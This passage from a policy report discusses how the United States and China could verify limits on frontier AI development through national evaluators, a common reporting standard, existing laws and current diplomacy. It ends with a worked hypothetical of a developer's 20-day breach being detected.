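| Secrets exposed to a rival | Fewest | Many | Most | Few directly, but one archive holds them all |

The best start would probably be to combine national evaluators with a small joint team. The national evaluators could do the daily work inside each developer. The joint team could read their full reports in a supervised room in the host state, question the evaluators and ask for more evidence. The team's members from the rival state would never use the developer's systems, so they would depend on what the national evaluators had decided to examine. They would therefore need the right to choose some of the samples themselves.

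### What a common standard would contain

Two states can't compare their evaluators' reports if one team read every job log and the other interviewed three managers. A common standard would need to specify at least seven things. The terms below are illustrative.

| Item | Possible minimum | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Any company or state body that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even if only its own staff use the model | A state leaving out its own laboratories or its unreleased models |
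| Access list | Each permission by name, such as job logs, code changes, checkpoints and chains of thought | Disputes over labels such as "grey-box" |
| Duration | Continuous presence, and at least 20 business days to test each new model | Developers preparing for a visit |
| Staff interviews | Private conversations with employees whom the evaluators choose, some of them at random | The company finding out who raised a concern |
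| Redaction categories | A closed list, such as architecture, training methods and security weaknesses, which never includes the existence of a breach or a refusal | A developer presenting bad news as a trade secret |
| Report format | One verdict for each clause (complied, breached or could not determine), plus a list of refused requests | Vague reports that each side reads as it likes |
| Deadlines | Five business days for a developer to request redactions, 30 days after each quarter for the report, and 72 hours for notice of a suspected breach | Delay until the finding no longer matters |

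Several of these terms already exist separately. California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a frontier model. The 20 business days come from the European Code, and METR's agreement with Anthropic fixes the redaction categories in advance. The limit on operations would need regular review as algorithms improve.

Evaluators need the "could not determine" verdict so that missing evidence does not force them to choose between an accusation and false reassurance. But a developer that had broken a rule would prefer this verdict to "breached", and could get it by deleting the relevant logs. The standard could remove this advantage by treating a second consecutive "could not determine" verdict as a breach if missing records or refused requests caused both.

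### Bodies and laws that could carry the standard

Several national AI institutes, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, have worked together in an international network since November 2024. In its joint tests, members run the same tasks on the same model and compare their results. The first test used Meta's openly published Llama 3.1. These tests are useful practice for writing the testing part of a standard, because the institutes can learn which instructions competent teams interpret differently. But testing a published model requires no access to a developer's staff or records, and China was not among the network's founding members.

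The European Union has stronger legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including source code. A developer that sells in Europe and refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act excludes systems that states use only for military or national security purposes, and it is doubtful whether it covers a model that an American or Chinese company uses only internally.

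American states have moved faster than Congress. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks of using models internally. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, all of which Anthropic supported. He argues that governments should now go further and require outside tests for four risks, including automated AI R&D. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could run these tests.

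California's newer laws on verification organisations and AI auditors could supply some of those private organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the state could require most of the leading American developers to use the common report format and protect staff who speak to evaluators. Illinois could adopt the same format for any auditing it requires. But the US Constitution forbids individual states to make treaties, so the federal government would have to make any commitments to China. It could also override state rules that conflict with the agreement.

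### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two main rivals, China and the United States, have had an official forum on AI since September 2026. It began as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first session. At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

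The White House announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how the two governments protect sensitive information. An evaluator standard would need much the same groundwork, so the channel could be a good place to develop it.

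Bessent came closest to the subject of evaluators on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would help both sides interpret a later report in the same way, but it would not let either side see the other's models.

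After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government seemed to have published an outcome.

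The United States is interested in safety rules but determined to win. After Shenzhen, Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he rejected any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent said in the same week that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted by VOA). This probably rules out an international inspectorate while he is president, but might still allow an agreement between the two countries that relies on national evaluators.

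Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the AI dialogue with the United States as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An international inspectorate would fit China's call for a UN role, while joint teams or reciprocal stationing would fit its emphasis on reciprocity. Neither government appears to have said publicly that it would admit the other's evaluators to its companies.

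Relations have also worsened over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models. China called the restriction "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. In comments reported by VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

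### What IFP and MIRI propose

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes 23 recommendations in response to the employees' July letter. It considers "pacing" too vague a term and proposes an if-then version. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI R&D could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed one, it would have incentives to move chips and staff from that work to serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

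This rule would be harder for an evaluator to check than a waiting period. She would need to establish that the developer had crossed the threshold and then track where its chips and researchers went. Anthropic withdrew a similar check of its computing power from METR's project.

Most of IFP's recommendations on verification concern technology. It wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $84 million a year and to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would fund prototypes, run hardware test sites and arrange the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also recommends that the United States use the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. National AI institutes would work together on both.

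IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to lengthen the American lead and give the United States more time to manage the risks. U.S. policymakers can pursue both these controls and inspections, but Chinese negotiators might not accept inspections as equal while the United States is trying to widen its lead.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an Executive Council. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. At 40 per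 cent of capacity, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and almost five years to reach the upper one.

Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until the chips could reliably report their own use. The plan also supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so neither country would have to rely only on a common body. Embedded evaluators would matter most for verifying the agreement's ban on certain AI research, because that research leaves fewer traces than a training run.

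MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the political will does not yet exist. They accept these drawbacks because they expect superintelligence built with present methods to threaten human survival. A government that considers this unlikely would probably find the drawbacks far too great.

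### Would states have to give up competitive ground?

Supporters of a more modest agreement could argue that neither side would have to lose ground to the other if equal terms took effect for both at the same time and the evaluators reported only on compliance. This argument is much stronger for verification than for the limit being verified, because an equal limit can still hurt one side more than the other.

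Suppose automation lets developers in the leading state advance at twice the old rate and those in the following state at 1.3 times the old rate. Over a year, the lead would grow by 0.7 years of progress at the old rate. If an agreement held both states to 1.2 times the old rate, the lead would not grow, so the leader would give up that 0.7-year gain even though the rule treats both states alike. The follower might object too, because the rule would keep it in second place.

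Any verification design that lets a rival's staff read training code also exposes more of the leading state's methods than of the follower's. The follower's inspectors may see methods that nobody at home has discovered, while the leader's inspectors will mostly see methods their own side already knows. National evaluators can reduce this difference by reading the sensitive material themselves and giving the rival only dates, counts and verdicts. The leader may also gain more from verification, because it could lose its lead if the follower secretly speeds up development.

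Openly published models create a different imbalance. DeepSeek and some other Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, so they have fewer secrets to lose than companies that keep their weights private. Anyone, including companies that no evaluator visits, can download a published model and use it for AI research the same day. The agreement could require developers to complete the waiting period before they publish a model, and evaluators could search a company's job logs for downloaded models as well as its own.

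Companies in third countries would still be free to use the model after publication, which would help those countries catch up with both rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States and China stopped without making others stop, the next closest competitor would probably reach the current frontier in a couple of years.

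Both governments would almost certainly keep evaluators out of military laboratories. They could exempt a fixed number of chips for military work and let inspectors count those chips but not check how they are used. Even a small exemption could allow a large training run. If a state with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, exempted 2 per cent of them, those 2,000 chips running at 40 per cent of capacity could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. This is more than twice what Wasil and colleagues estimated for the largest training runs of 2024. A smaller exemption would reduce the risk, but the armed forces would resist it, and neither side could be sure that the other had declared all its military chips.

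Simultaneous entry into force is easier to arrange than equal exposure, but a shared start date is not enough. One state's developers might finish a powerful model the week before and start using it before any waiting period applied. One state might also need six months to clear its evaluators for secret work when the other's were already cleared and in place. The agreement could cover models that already existed on the first day and take effect only when both sides had evaluators in place. Each state could also give the other a hash of its declaration before either revealed the contents, so that neither could change its declaration after reading the other's.

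Reports limited to compliance can still do harm by revealing what a developer's models can do. Suppose safeguards become compulsory once a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. If evaluators reported that a developer had complied with this clause, the rival would learn that such a model exists, perhaps months before its release. If evaluators normally commented, the rival could also learn something from their refusal to comment.

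Evaluators could hide some of this by issuing the same form every quarter, with one overall verdict for each developer. "Complied" could mean either that a developer had adequate safeguards or that its models had never reached the threshold. This works only while everyone complies, because reporting a breach would reveal that the developer had crossed the threshold, and the rival would need some of the details to decide how to respond.

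States would probably give up little to verify dates and counts, especially if their own evaluators handle the sensitive evidence. They would give up more to verify what a model can do or how its developer trained it. A leading state that took part would accept some loss in return for knowing that its rival had slowed down too.

### A year under an agreement

Imagine that State A and State B, each with two covered developers, agree that no new frontier model may help with AI research until 60 days after its developer finishes training it. Tests of the model don't count as research. National evaluators work inside each developer and report every quarter. Two reviewers from each state read the full reports in the host state's supervised room. If the reviewers disagree, either state can take the dispute to a panel with one member from each state and a chair from a third country.

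On 1 January the two governments exchange hashes of their declarations, and the next day they exchange the declarations themselves. A developer in State A finishes training a model on 20 January. According to its job logs, researchers first used the model on 25 March, 64 days later. The evaluators submit their reports by 30 April, and the public versions include only the finding that all four developers complied.

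In the second quarter, a developer in State B refuses to let the evaluators interview an engineer, and the evaluators record the refusal. In response, the reviewers from State A choose 20 days at random and ask for the job logs from each. The logs contain no sign of early use, so the reviewers accept the verdict that the developer complied.

The same developer finishes a new model on 10 July and declares that its researchers first used it on 12 September, 64 days later. The national evaluators agree with this date, and their report reaches the reviewers on 30 October. But State A's reviewers notice a large job that began on 3 August under the label "evaluation". During that job, the new model wrote 212 changes to the company's training code.

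State B replies that this was a test of how well the model could do AI research, which the agreement allows. That is reasonable, since the obvious way to test a model's research ability is to give it research to do. State A's reviewers ask whether the developer then used any of the changes, but they don't get a clear answer. On 9 November, State A takes the dispute to the panel, which has 20 business days to decide.

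The panel watches the developer's engineers compute a hash of each of the 212 changes and search for matches in the record of code used to train the next model, so it doesn't need to read the code itself. The engineers find three matches, which the company adopted on 19 August, 40 days after training ended. On 7 December the panel rules that the developer used the model for research 20 days too early. It finds no evidence that managers planned this. The developer has to remove the three changes and wait an extra 20 days before using its next model for research, and the evaluators will check both in later reports.

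The public ruling mentions a 20-day breach but not code. State A's government still learns that by August its rival, State B, had a model that could write usable training code. State B has lost a secret because of the breach, even though the reviewers never saw how the model worked.

If State B had refused to let the panel search the record, the panel could have returned a verdict of "could not determine". The agreement might let State A respond to such a refusal by suspending its own waiting period for one model. The prospect of this would deter State B from refusing only if State B valued State A's restraint more than whatever it was hiding. The suspension could also be the first step towards both states abandoning the limit.

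Even without a refusal, the process was slow. State A received the report 72 days after the breach and the ruling after 110 days, though the waiting period was only 60 days. The rule requiring notice of a suspected breach within 72 hours did not help, because State B's evaluators had accepted the label "evaluation" and suspected nothing. Under reciprocal stationing, State A's inspectors might have questioned the job in August, but they might also have read all 212 changes. Under mutual recognition alone, State A would have received a report that the developer had complied and would probably never have heard of the job.
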